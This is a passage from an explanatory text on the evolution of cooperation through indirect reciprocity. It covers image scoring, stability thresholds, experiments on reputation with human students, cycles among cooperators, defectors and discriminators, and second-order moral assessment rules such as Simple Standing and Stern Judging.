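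To find the conditions for stability, Nowak and Sigmund add up each strategy's payoffs over all rounds. A shorter way to the same result is to follow a single act of help. The donor pays $c$ and has a good reputation until it next acts as donor, when its new action replaces the old mark. The question is how often it will be a recipient in the meantime. It is a recipient in the next round with probability $w/2$, in the next two rounds with probability $(w/2)^2$, and so on. The expected number of times is

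$$\frac{w}{2} + \left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^3 + \dots = \frac{w}{2-w} = \frac{N-1}{N+1}.$$

Each time, the good reputation makes a difference only if the donor is a discriminator who knows it, which happens with probability $qz$. Defectors refuse in any case, and discriminators who know nothing about the recipient help in any case. The value of a good reputation, compared with a bad one, is therefore

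$$V = b\,q\,z\,\frac{N-1}{N+1}.$$

A donor gains by helping if $V$ is greater than $c$. The earlier examples are a simpler case because everyone acts as donor and recipient once per round, so each good mark lasts for exactly one turn as recipient and is worth $3z$. This is 1.5 if 50% of players are discriminators, which is more than the cost of 1, but only 0.6 if 20% are.

Discriminators are evolutionarily stable against defectors if helping pays when nearly everyone discriminates, that is, when $z$ is close to 1. However long the game lasts, $(N-1)/(N+1)$ stays below 1, so $V$ stays below $bq$. Stability therefore requires $bq > c$, or

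$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

If this holds, the game must also last long enough. Solving $bq\,(N-1)/(N+1) > c$ for $N$ gives

$$N > \frac{bq + c}{bq - c}.$$

For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the game must last more than 2 rounds on average if discriminators know every reputation, and more than 5 if they know half of them. As $q$ falls towards one third, the required number of rounds grows without limit. The table gives the value of a good reputation when nearly everyone discriminates. Helping is worthwhile where the value is above 1.

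| Average number of rounds | $q = 1$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 2.88 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

Whether a single defector among discriminators does better than they do depends on the number of rounds. With $q = 1$, a discriminator earns an average of 1 per round, since it is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1. The defector earns an average of 1.5 in the first round, while its reputation is still good. By the second round there is an even chance that it has refused someone, so its average falls to 0.75, and in the third it falls to 0.375. In total, the defector is ahead by 0.25 after two rounds and behind by 0.375 after three. If the game has a random length that averages two rounds, the defector and the discriminators earn the same on average.

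Very few rounds can be enough when $b$ is much larger than $c$. For the values in Nowak and Sigmund's first simulations, $b = 10c$ and $q = 1$, the formula gives about 1.2 rounds. The formula does not apply exactly to numerical scores and many strategies, but it helps explain why 2.5 encounters per player were enough.

Where defectors are already common, discriminators gain ground only if their share exceeds

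$$z_{\min} = \frac{c}{bq}\cdot\frac{N+1}{N-1}.$$

In a game of ten rounds on average, this share is 41% when discriminators know every reputation and 81% when they know half. At this share, $V$ equals $c$, so helping and refusing are equally profitable and the two strategies earn the same. Above it, helping is always profitable, even when the recipient is a defector. A discriminator that refuses a defector therefore loses more than it saves, and unconditional cooperators, which this model leaves out, would earn more.

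### The comparison with Hamilton's rule

The condition $q > c/b$ resembles a famous result in biology. In the 1960s William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour costly help between relatives if

$$r > \frac{c}{b},$$

where $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the probability that a gene in the helper is also present in the recipient through common descent. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half and half-siblings one quarter. If $b$ is three times $c$, selection can favour helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling. Nowak and Sigmund describe their own condition as Hamilton's rule with acquaintance in place of relatedness.

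The two conditions look alike because both count only part of the benefit in favour of helping. A gene for helping relatives gains from the benefit $b$ only to the extent that the recipient carries it too, and a helpful donor gains only if a later donor knows that it helped.

The similarity has limits, though. In Hamilton's case the recipient itself may carry the gene, so the benefit counts at once. With indirect reciprocity, the benefit has to come later from a third party, which requires both further rounds and enough discriminators. Written in the same form, the full condition is

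$$q\,z\,\frac{N-1}{N+1} > \frac{c}{b}.$$

Suppose discriminators know 90% of reputations and make up 70% of a population that plays ten rounds on average. The left-hand side is then 0.52. That is enough if the benefit of help is three times its cost, but not if it is 1.9 times. Under the simple condition $q > c/b$, a benefit of 1.12 times the cost would be enough.

Unlike the relatedness between two siblings, $q$ depends on population size and on how information spreads. If the same number of people see each act, $q$ is smaller in a larger population. Talking about absent people raises $q$, which is why Nowak and Sigmund thought the evolution of language had helped indirect reciprocity. According to Takács and colleagues, whether building a reputation is worthwhile also depends on population size, as well as on the reliability of transmitted reputations and the number of future interactions.

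### When a better reputation stops paying

With numerical scores, a player can have more reputation than it needs. If others help anyone with a score of at least 0, points above 0 bring no extra help and only let the player refuse to help others later without falling below 0.

In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's evolutionary simulations, players helped only if the recipient's score was at least $k$ and their own score was below $h$, so they stopped helping once their own reputation was high enough. With 100 players who all knew each other's scores, the most frequent strategy had $k = 0$ and $h = 1$. A player using this strategy helps when its own score is 0, which raises the score to 1, and then refuses the next recipient, which brings it back to 0. The player therefore always qualifies for help but gives it only every other time.

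Cooperation in these simulations was 55%, the same as it would be if everyone used this strategy. Each player acts as donor about five times per generation and starts by helping, so it helps slightly more than half the time. If the same players considered only the recipient's score, with $k = 0$, they would all help every time. Letting players stop helping once their own reputation is good enough therefore reduces cooperation by almost half.

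A reserve of reputation is more valuable when few observers see each act. Nowak and Sigmund repeated the simulations with 20 players and an average of ten observers per encounter. An observer who missed a player's help but saw its next refusal would now give that player a score of −1 and refuse to help it. This would often happen to a player whose score alternates between 0 and 1. The most frequent strategy now had $h = 4$, so players using it kept helping until their own score reached 4. Cooperation was 57%, hardly more than before.

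Another set of strategies used a player's own score in the opposite way. These players helped if the recipient's score was at least $k$ or if their own score was below $h$. Players with a poor reputation therefore helped anyone, to improve their own standing.

| Strategy | Everyone knows every score | About ten observers per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Helps good recipients, but stops when its own score is high | 55% | 57% |
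| Helps good recipients, and helps anyone when its own score is low | 70% | 80% |

The two columns also differ in population size and number of encounters per player, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of information. Cooperation rates are higher in the second row, but players who are repairing their reputation help defectors too, and unconditional defectors were the most frequent single strategy in those simulations.

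All four rates are far above the earlier figure of less than 0.1% for players who look only at their own score, among whom a good reputation is worth nothing.

### Do people invest strategically?

The formula for $V$ suggests that people who care only about their own payoff should help while others can still reward them for it, and stop when that is no longer possible. Two experiments from the same research group tested this by combining helping rounds with a public-goods game, in which several players decide at the same time whether to pay into a common pool. Contributions to such pools usually decline over time, which makes the effect of reputation easier to see.

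Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, reports the first experiment, which he ran with Milinski and Krambeck. They divided 114 first-year students into 19 groups of six. Each student started with 20 Deutschmarks (DM) and played under a pseudonym. In a helping round, each student was a donor once and a recipient once. The donor saw the recipient's past decisions in both games and could then pay DM 2.50 to give the recipient DM 4. No two players ever swapped roles, so recipients could not repay their donors directly.

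In a public-goods round, each student could pay DM 2.50 into a pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among all six players, whether or not they had paid. Contributors got back only DM 0.83 from their own contribution and so lost DM 1.67. To break even, contributing had to bring them extra help later worth about 42% of one DM 4 gift.

Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the pool started high and did not decline significantly. The other nine groups played eight public-goods rounds in a row, and their contributions fell steadily. When they then switched to eight helping rounds, cooperation recovered at once. Students who had contributed little to the pool were more likely to be refused help in the first helping round, so their partners were using their record from the earlier game.

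All groups finished with four public-goods rounds. In round 17, the experimenters told about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions collapsed in those groups but held up in the others, which played the same rounds. This difference appeared whether or not the groups had alternated between the games earlier. The prospect of needing help later kept contributions high.

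The reward system also cost very little to run. A donor who refused to help a non-contributor saved DM 2.50, whereas punishing someone costs the punisher money in experiments where players can fine each other. Groups that alternated between the games earned significantly more from their first eight public-goods rounds than the other groups.

These results support Milinski's claim that reputation is a currency that people can earn in one game and use in another. He also describes experiments in which players rewarded donations to charity and to climate protection. But his stronger claim, that any costly investment in others improves a reputation, is too broad. By his own account, people who pay to punish defectors gain no reputation, even when the punishment is justified and helps the group.

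The students' response to the announcement in round 17 had another possible explanation. Keeping track of two games at once may have overloaded them, so they cooperated because it was simplest. Once they knew that only one game remained, they may have had enough attention left to work out that free riding paid better. Semmann and his colleagues therefore designed an experiment that varied only whether others could connect a contribution with the person who later needed help.

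This time 120 students in 20 groups of six each received two pseudonyms. They used the transferable name in every helping round and in some public-goods rounds, so later donors could see what they had contributed under it. They used the non-transferable name only in the other public-goods rounds, and the computer never showed those decisions again. The students always knew which name they were using. They drew their connecting cables from a tangled bunch so even the experimenters could not tell who had made which decision.

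After ten practice rounds, half of the groups played ten public-goods rounds with the transferable name and then five with the other. The remaining groups used the names in the opposite order. The average share of students who contributed was as follows:

| Order of names | Transferable name | Non-transferable name |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable name first | 63.0% | 43.7% |
| Non-transferable name first | 66.0% | 48.2% |

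The difference was 19 percentage points in one order and 18 in the other, so it does not come from students contributing less as the game went on. Contributions also rose when students switched from the non-transferable to the transferable name, which the overload explanation would not predict.

None of these fifteen rounds was a helping round, but the students did not know the schedule. Those who contributed more under the transferable name did so to build a reputation that they never had a chance to use. In the model's terms, they were responding to the expected value of a good reputation, as investors do.

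Reputation does not explain all of their behaviour, however. Almost half of the students contributed under a name that could never bring them any help. Semmann suggests that playing the two games together may itself have raised cooperation. A model in which people contribute only for the benefits of a good reputation would predict no contributions under that name.

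## Thresholds and cycles among cooperators, defectors and discriminators

Earning a good reputation by helping others brings a net benefit only while enough players discriminate, and the share of discriminators changes as strategies spread. In Nowak and Sigmund's computer simulations, that share sometimes grew until almost everyone discriminated and sometimes shrank until cooperation collapsed. A model with three strategies and two rounds explains much of this behaviour and can be solved by hand.

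### Cooperation that comes and goes

In their first run, players who helped anyone with a score of at least 0 eventually displaced all others, but the outcome was unclear at first. The initial thresholds for helping ranged from −5 to +6. After ten generations, −1, 0, +2 and +5 had all become more common, and players using +2 or +5 refused to help anyone without a record. After 20 generations, −4, −1 and 0 dominated, and after 150 almost everyone used 0.

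Nowak and Sigmund found that about two encounters per player can be enough for cooperation to win, even though many defectors escape punishment. A defector with exactly two encounters is denied help only if it is the donor in the first and the recipient in the second, which happens one time in four.

They then added mutation. Each offspring had a probability of 0.001 of using a random strategy instead of its parent's, and 300 pairings per generation gave players six encounters on average. The population no longer settled on one strategy. Cooperation and defection alternated without end, in a cycle of three steps:

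1. Discriminators displace defectors. They help each other and refuse defectors, so they earn more once there are enough of them.
2. Unconditional cooperators drift in. When nobody defects, everyone has a good reputation and discriminators help everyone. The two strategies then behave identically and earn the same, so only chance changes their shares.
3. Defectors return. If chance has made discriminators rare, a bad reputation costs a defector very little.

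Unconditional cooperators cause cooperation to collapse, even though they never refuse to help anyone. When Nowak and Sigmund left them out of the simulations, cooperative populations lasted much longer.

### The two-round model

In the simplest version, everyone is donor once and recipient once in each of two rounds. Discriminators help everyone in the first round, when nobody has a record, and only good recipients in the second. By then the defectors have lost their good reputation, so a fraction $x + z$ of the population is good. The payoffs are:

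| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperators** | $b(x+z) - c$ | $b(x+z) - c$ |
| **Unconditional defectors** | $b(x+z)$ | $bx$ |
| **Discriminators** | $b(x+z) - c$ | $(b-c)(x+z)$ |

The replicator equation depends only on differences between payoffs, so one can subtract the defectors' total from all three. This leaves

$$\pi_X = bz - 2c, \qquad \pi_Y = 0, \qquad \pi_Z = bz - 2c + cy.$$

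Compared with a defector, a cooperator loses $c$ twice and gains $b$ whenever its second-round donor is a discriminator. The same holds for a discriminator, except that it loses $c$ only once if its second-round recipient is a defector, which happens with probability $y$.

Inserting these payoffs into the replicator equation gives the change in the share of discriminators:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = yz\,[(b-c)z - c].$$

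If any defectors are present, discriminators become more common when $z$ is above $c/(b-c)$ and less common when it is below. At exactly this value their share stays constant, so the line

$$z = \frac{c}{b-c}$$

divides the possible populations into two regions, and no population crosses from one to the other unless chance moves it. Below the line defectors take over. Above it they eventually disappear. The line exists only if $b$ is greater than $2c$, since otherwise $z$ would have to be 1 or more. (Nowak and Sigmund's typescript prints $b/(b-c)$ for one end of the line, which is greater than 1 and must be a misprint.)

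The equation does not include the return from defection to cooperation. A population of defectors is stable, and discriminators can spread only after chance has raised their share above the threshold. When $b = 10c$, as in the simulations, the threshold is one ninth, so a population of 100 needs at least 12 discriminators. Mutation and chance can produce that many in a small population, but in an infinitely large one without mutation, defection would be permanent.

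### Invasions that defeat themselves

For $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the line is at $z = 1/3$. In a population without defectors, cooperators and discriminators both have a normalised payoff of $4z - 2$, and a rare defector has 0. Defectors can therefore begin to spread whenever fewer than half the players discriminate. What happens next depends on the share of discriminators when the defectors arrive:

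- Below 1/3, defectors spread and take over.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2, defectors spread at first and then die out.
- Above 1/2, defectors decline from the start.

In the middle zone, defectors do well at first because they meet many unconditional cooperators. Discriminators do not help defectors in the second round, so they earn more than cooperators, though still less than defectors. The share of cooperators falls while the other two strategies grow. Eventually defectors meet so many discriminators that they earn less than average and disappear.

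One can calculate where such an invasion ends with the help of a quantity that the mathematician Josef Hofbauer found, $x[(b-c)z - c]/z^2$, which stays constant throughout. If the share of discriminators is $z_0$ before a very small invasion and $z_1$ after it has failed, then

$$\frac{1}{z_0} + \frac{1}{z_1} = \frac{b}{c}.$$

For $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, this gives the following outcomes:

| Discriminators before the invasion | Largest share of defectors | Discriminators afterwards |
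|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 40% | 13% | 67% |
| 35% | 40% | 87.5% |

The closer the defectors come to winning, the better protected the population is afterwards. Nowak and Sigmund call these invasions Pyrrhic victories.

Frequent invasion attempts by defectors can therefore protect cooperation. Between attempts, the shares of cooperators and discriminators drift at random. If defectors appear often, some will probably arrive while the share of discriminators is between 1/3 and 1/2, and their failed invasion will lift that share back above 1/2. If defectors appear rarely, the share can drift below 1/3 before any arrive, and the next invasion then succeeds.

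Small populations need far more frequent invasions, because chance changes the shares faster in them. If each generation is a random sample of the previous one, a share takes very roughly a dozen generations to drift from 1/2 to 1/3 with 100 players, and over a thousand with 10,000. Many single defectors also die out by chance before they can spread, and these failed invasions have no restoring effect.

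### Why the length of the game matters

The middle zone shrinks when the game has more rounds. With $N$ rounds, defectors can begin to spread if

$$z < \frac{Nc}{(N-1)b},$$

and they take over if $z$ is also below the solution of

$$z + z^2 + \dots + z^{N-1} = \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

For $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the middle zone runs from 33% to 50% with two rounds, from 26% to 37.5% with three, and only from 25% to 28% with ten.

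If the game instead continues after each round with a constant probability $w$, the two thresholds merge at $z = c/(wb)$ and the middle zone disappears. Defectors decline above this value and take over below it. In a game that lasts two rounds on average, $w$ is 1/2, so the threshold is 50% for $b = 4$ and $c = 1$. An invasion that would defeat itself in a game of exactly two rounds succeeds here.

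The difference comes from the last round. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector saves $c$ but gets a bad reputation, which has no effect in the last round because nobody is left to act on it. In the two-round model, discriminators refuse only in the last round, so they never lose help by refusing. With a constant chance of another round, any refusal may lose the discriminator help later.

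Nowak and Sigmund show that the two-round model has the same equations as a model of direct reciprocity, the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $w = 1/2$, in which tit-for-tat players take the place of discriminators. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Refusing to cooperate with a defector does not harm the player's relations with anyone else, however long the game lasts.

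In direct reciprocity, longer games widen the middle zone. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) gives its limits as $(1-w)c/[w(b-c)]$ and $c/(wb)$. For $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and an average of ten rounds, the zone runs from about 4% to 28%. Self-defeating invasions are thus much more robust in direct reciprocity than in indirect reciprocity under image scoring.

### Uncertain first help

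The dynamics change again if discriminators help strangers only with probability $p$ in the first round. Those who refuse get a bad reputation and lose help in the second round. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators now earn more than discriminators whenever $z$ is above $c/(b-c)$, so selection increases the cooperators' share, which previously could grow only by chance.

Each strategy now has another that can displace it. Cooperators replace discriminators, defectors exploit cooperators, and discriminators defeat defectors if they are common enough. Above the line, the population moves in closed loops around a centre at

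$$x = p\left(1 - \frac{2c}{b}\right), \qquad y = (1-p)\left(1 - \frac{2c}{b}\right), \qquad z = \frac{2c}{b}.$$

With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, the centre is at 45% cooperators, 5% defectors and 50% discriminators. These are also the average shares over a complete loop of any size.

The model neither pulls the population back towards the centre nor pushes it away, so a population that starts on a large loop stays on it until something disturbs it. A series of random disturbances can make the loops larger, and once the share of discriminators falls below 1/3, defectors take over. This threshold is the same as in the version where first help is certain, although the population moves very differently above it.

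As $p$ approaches 1, the defectors' share at the centre approaches zero, and the centre approaches the mixture of cooperators and discriminators with $z = 1/2$, the upper limit of the middle zone. Since evolution favours discriminators who trust strangers more, the closed loops may be temporary.

### When intended help fails

Players sometimes intend to help but make a mistake or lack the means. These execution errors give some players a bad reputation even when nobody defects on purpose. Discriminators then refuse some recipients whom unconditional cooperators would help, so the two strategies no longer earn the same payoff.

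Brandt and Sigmund studied this in a population that players enter and leave one by one, so that newcomers meet players who already have a record. An intended act of help fails with probability $\epsilon$, discriminators know the recipient's last action with probability $q$, and the game continues with probability $w$. Apart from a common factor, the payoffs relative to defectors are

$$\pi_X = f, \qquad \pi_Y = 0, \qquad \pi_Z = f\,(1 - q + qg), \qquad f = wb(1-\epsilon)qz - c.$$

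Here $f$ is the average net return on trying to help, $g$ is the fraction of players with a good reputation, and $1 - q + qg$ is how often a discriminator tries to help. If $f$ is positive, cooperators earn more than discriminators because they help more often. If it is negative, they earn less for the same reason. Without defectors, the population therefore settles where $f = 0$, at

$$z = \frac{c}{wb(1-\epsilon)q}.$$

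With $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $w = 0.9$, $q = 0.9$ and an error rate of 5%, about 32% of the population discriminates, the rest cooperates unconditionally, and 93% of encounters end in help. If discriminators knew too few reputations, the formula would give them a share above 1, and defectors would win from any mixed starting point.

Cooperators and discriminators coexist stably as long as there are no defectors. But all three strategies earn the same when $f = 0$, so every population with that share of discriminators is at rest, whatever the proportions of cooperators and defectors. In the example, populations on this line of rest points with up to about 21% defectors return to the line after a small disturbance, though not necessarily to the same point. With more defectors, a slight loss of discriminators leads to complete defection.

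Random disturbances can gradually move the population along the line to its unstable part. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, therefore concludes that cooperation can last for some time in this model but will eventually break down.

Errors also make unconditional cooperators useful. If there are no unconditional cooperators and discriminators know every reputation, accidental failures to help eventually ruin everyone's reputation, just as a few defectors can. Unconditional cooperators usually have a good reputation, so discriminators who meet them can recover their own by helping.

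Earlier papers had disagreed about whether image scoring survives such errors. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that it cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur. That year, Fishman found a stable mixture of cooperators and discriminators that defectors could not invade. Brandt and Sigmund trace the disagreement to different assumptions about the length of the game. Panchanathan and Boyd assumed a constant probability of another round, whereas Fishman assumed a fixed number of rounds that everyone started together.

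The last round again explains the difference. In Fishman's setting, nobody has a record in the first round, so refusals based on reputation happen only later. An unusually large share of them come in the last round, when refusing has no later consequences, which gives discriminators a small advantage. With three rounds, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and very rare errors, the population settles at about 67% discriminators, far above the 37.5% needed to repel defectors. With ten rounds, it settles at 28.3%, just above the 27.8% needed. The mixture is still stable, but random disturbances could easily push it below the threshold.

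With only two rounds, discriminators would replace the cooperators entirely, because none of the discriminators' refusals would have consequences. Brandt and Sigmund point out that synchronised games are easy to set up in a laboratory but unlikely in nature. Fishman's result is therefore a weak basis for expecting image scoring to last outside the laboratory. However, Sigmund cites other models in which the mixture resists defectors because players learn more of each other's reputations over time.

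### What the versions have in common

The table compares the results where $b$ is large enough, and reputations well enough known, for discriminators to have a chance.

| Version of the model | Cooperators and discriminators alone | What happens when a few defectors appear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds, no errors | Shares change only by chance | They take over, rise and then vanish, or decline at once |
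| Two rounds, uncertain first help | Settle at $z = c/(b-c)$ | Above the line, they rise and fall in closed loops |
| Random number of rounds, no errors | Shares change only by chance | They take over below one threshold and decline above it |
| Random number of rounds, execution errors | Settle at one mixture | They earn the same as the others, and chance eventually lets them win |
| Three or more fixed rounds, execution errors | Settle at one mixture | They decline |

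In every row, defectors beat unconditional cooperators when nobody discriminates, and a population of defectors resists a small number of discriminators. Cooperation therefore always needs a minimum share of discriminators. The closed loops, the self-defeating invasions and the stable mixtures each depend on details such as whether the game has a fixed length.

The weakness of discriminators against unconditional cooperators is also very general. Glynatsi and colleagues derive exact conditions for evolutionary stability in long games where everyone shares the same view of each player. The improvement in reputation from helping must be worth more than $c$ where a strategy prescribes help, and less than $c$ where it prescribes refusal. Under a first-order rule, helping improves a donor's reputation equally whoever the recipient is, so both conditions cannot hold at once. Discriminators are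 therefore not evolutionarily stable under such a rule for any $b$, $c$ or error rate.

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) contains a similar result for a group of rules in which a newcomer's payoff changes linearly with how often it helps the existing population. The newcomer then does best by always helping or by never helping, unless the two are equally good. The existing population can therefore keep out unconditional defectors or unconditional cooperators, but not both.

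Brandt and Sigmund also considered players who ignore the recipient's record and help whenever they themselves received help in the previous round. There is then no threshold, and defectors win from any mixed starting point, regardless of the error rate or the length of the game. This is because helping a stranger does not increase the donor's own chance of receiving help. People in experiments nevertheless often pass help on in this way, and Brandt and Sigmund knew of no theoretical explanation for it.

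## Why refusing to help a defector causes trouble

Cooperation needs a minimum share of discriminators, but in most versions of the model little protects that share, because discriminators lose reputation under image scoring when they refuse to help defectors. These refusals help the population by reducing what defectors earn. But observers look only at the action, so a discriminator who refuses a defector gets the same bad reputation as the defector, and other discriminators will then refuse to help it. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, describe a bad reputation under image scoring as contagious.

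### One encounter

An example population has 10% unconditional cooperators, 10% unconditional defectors and 80% discriminators, with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. Everyone knows every reputation, reputation depends on the last action, and each player is donor and recipient once per round. Player A, a discriminator, is the donor and meets B, a defector with a bad reputation.

A will be a recipient once before it next acts as donor. If its reputation is good when it is the recipient, 90% of donors will help it, giving it an average benefit of 2.7. If its reputation is bad, only the unconditional cooperators will help it, and the average benefit is 0.3.

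| | Cost now | Expected help later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A helps B** | −1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| **A refuses B** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

By refusing, A saves 1 and loses 2.4. An unconditional cooperator in the same position would help B and end up 1.4 ahead.

Discriminators often meet players with a bad reputation, because reputations in this population settle at 50% good. Four out of five players with a bad reputation are discriminators who refused someone. Per round, cooperators earn 1.7, discriminators 1.0 and defectors 0.3. Discriminators always earn exactly the population average in this version of the model, so selection neither raises nor lowers their share. They lose payoff by driving out the defectors, and the unconditional cooperators take over the defectors' share of the population.

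Whether A does better by refusing B depends only on how many players discriminate, not on B's reputation. If fewer than a third do, A does better by refusing any recipient, even one with a good reputation. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, make the same objection that image scoring gives a player no reason to help some partners and refuse others.

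### Drift, cheap help and errors

In simulations reported in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein found that image scoring supported cooperation only if random drift was strong or helpers lost very little. Strong drift can let a strategy persist although another earns slightly more, and when helpers lose almost nothing, players gain almost nothing by helping less. Both conditions were fairly favourable in Nowak and Sigmund's first simulations, which had 100 players and gave recipients ten times what helpers lost.

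Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd studied the problem through errors, which cause it even when there are no defectors. If everyone discriminates and 5% of intended help fails, the share of good players shrinks by 5% each round. Fewer than half are good after 14 rounds and about a tenth after 45.

*A tale of two defectors* therefore concludes that indirect reciprocity needs more information than image scoring uses, because observers have to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation is evolutionarily stable despite errors under Sugden's standing rule, which makes this distinction.

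Sigmund recalls that he and Nowak, who invented image scoring, wrote in 1998 that Sugden's strategy was probably a good approximation to how indirect reciprocity really works. Direct reciprocity has a similar problem and remedy. One mistake between two tit-for-tat players sets off a chain of retaliation, and a variant called contrite tit-for-tat ends it by using the idea of standing.

### Justified refusal

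Under the standing rule, A can refuse B and keep its good reputation. A's payoff is then 2.7 if it refuses and 1.7 if it helps. Refusing a good recipient still ruins A's reputation, so A does better by helping in that case. The discriminator's behaviour now gives A the higher payoff in both situations.

Many other rules could distinguish between recipients. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through all of them up to the third order in *How should we define goodness?* (2004) and *The leading eight* (2006). A third-order rule can depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. This makes eight cases, and the donor can be judged good or bad in each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. A player also needs a strategy for whether to help, given its own reputation and the recipient's. These reputations have four combinations, so there are $2^4 = 16$ strategies.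 Together, the rules and strategies make 4,096 combinations, most of which are useless.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations under which nearly everyone cooperates when errors are rare, and which no small group of players acting differently can invade. Eight rules passed, now known as the leading eight. None is first-order. Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that they share:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
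- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors can become good again by helping a good recipient.

These principles determine how to judge the donor in five of the eight cases. The rules differ over good donors who help bad recipients, bad donors who help bad recipients, and bad donors who refuse to help bad recipients. The donor in each of these three cases can be judged either good or bad, which gives the eight rules.

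Two of the eight, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, ignore the donor's own earlier reputation and are therefore second-order:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

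Simple Standing differs from image scoring only in the last row. This is enough to reverse the result of the encounter between A and B:

| | A helps B | A refuses B | Advantage of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 1.7 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| **Simple Standing** | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| **Stern Judging** | −0.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Under Simple Standing, A gets a good reputation whether or not A helps B, the defector, so refusing saves exactly the cost of helping. Under Stern Judging, helping B would also give A a bad reputation, so an unconditional cooperator loses much more than under Simple Standing.

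When everyone discriminates, a good reputation is worth exactly $b$ under either rule, according to Glynatsi and colleagues. They use this to work out how much error the rules can withstand. Suppose that observers assign the wrong reputation with probability $\mu$, that intended help fails with probability $\epsilon$, and that observers mistake a refusal for help with probability $\eta$. Both rules are then evolutionarily stable if

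$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\epsilon)(1-\eta)}.$$

If all three error rates are 5%, the benefit must exceed about 1.23 times the cost. If the benefit is three times the cost, the rates can rise to about 22%. Stern Judging has often done best of the leading eight in evolutionary simulations, but this condition does not explain why, because it is the same for Simple Standing. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that Stern Judging does better because it imposes a larger loss on players who deviate.

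Sixteen further rules support full cooperation if $b$ is more than $2c$. Under these rules, a bad donor regains a good reputation by refusing to help a good recipient. A bad player therefore saves $c$ the next time it meets a good recipient, so a good reputation is worth only $b - c$, which must exceed the cost of helping, $c$.

### What second-order rules require

When Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested the stability of the leading eight, they assumed that the whole population judges by one rule and asked only whether players who act differently can spread. They did not consider players who judge differently. Sigmund reports that when some players use Simple Standing and others Stern Judging, neither group has an advantage, and any mixture of the two persists.

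Discriminators also have difficulty spreading under Simple Standing and Stern Judging when most of the population defects, because a defector who refuses a bad recipient becomes good and then gets help from the few discriminators. Sasaki and colleagues show that discriminators must make up more than $c/b$ of the population to spread under these rules, about the same share as under image scoring. They propose Staying instead, a rule under which observers ignore encounters with bad recipients, so good discriminators stay good when they refuse defectors, and bad defectors stay bad. If assessment errors are very rare, discriminators can then spread from a very small share even when $b$ is only slightly larger than $c$. One of the leading eight has the same effect on reputations, but it requires observers to watch and judge every encounter.

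The most common criticism is that judging a refusal takes a lot of information. To judge A's refusal to help B, an observer must know B's reputation, which depends on how B treated C, on C's reputation at the time, and so on back through earlier encounters. A shared public record solves this problem, but without one, observers may come to disagree about who is good. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, add that almost all such rules rely on people passing on reputations truthfully and at no cost. They cite a result by Suzuki and Kimura that even a small cost of building or spreading reputations makes cooperation impossible, because everyone would rather leave the work to others.

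Many participants in experiments also seem to judge by actions alone. This has encouraged researchers to try to make first-order records work by changing some other assumption. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, lets donors choose whom to help, so they never need to refuse anyone.

### Knowledge that grows with age

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, keep the last-action mark and drop only the assumption that $q$, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, is constant. They show that if $q$ is constant, defectors earn as much as cooperators and discriminators whenever those two earn the same. This holds for any distribution of the number of rounds, provided players enter the population one by one.

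They then let $q$ rise with age, as it would if people's circles of acquaintances grew. The idea comes from a model by Mojdeh Mohtashemi and Lik Mui, in which recipients gain their donor's acquaintances. Discriminators who help strangers now refuse more often as they get older. A player's reputation reflects its previous action, taken when it knew fewer people and refused less, so the reputation is slightly better than its current behaviour would earn.

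Suppose players live for exactly four rounds, with $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and a 5% chance that intended help fails. If discriminators know half of all reputations throughout their lives, all three strategies earn the same when 70% of players discriminate. If they instead know 20% in the first round, 40% in the second, 60% in the third and 80% in the fourth, the average is still one half, and defectors still do better than cooperators only if fewer than 70% of players discriminate. But cooperators and discriminators now earn the same when 88% of players discriminate, so small disturbances no longer allow defectors to spread.

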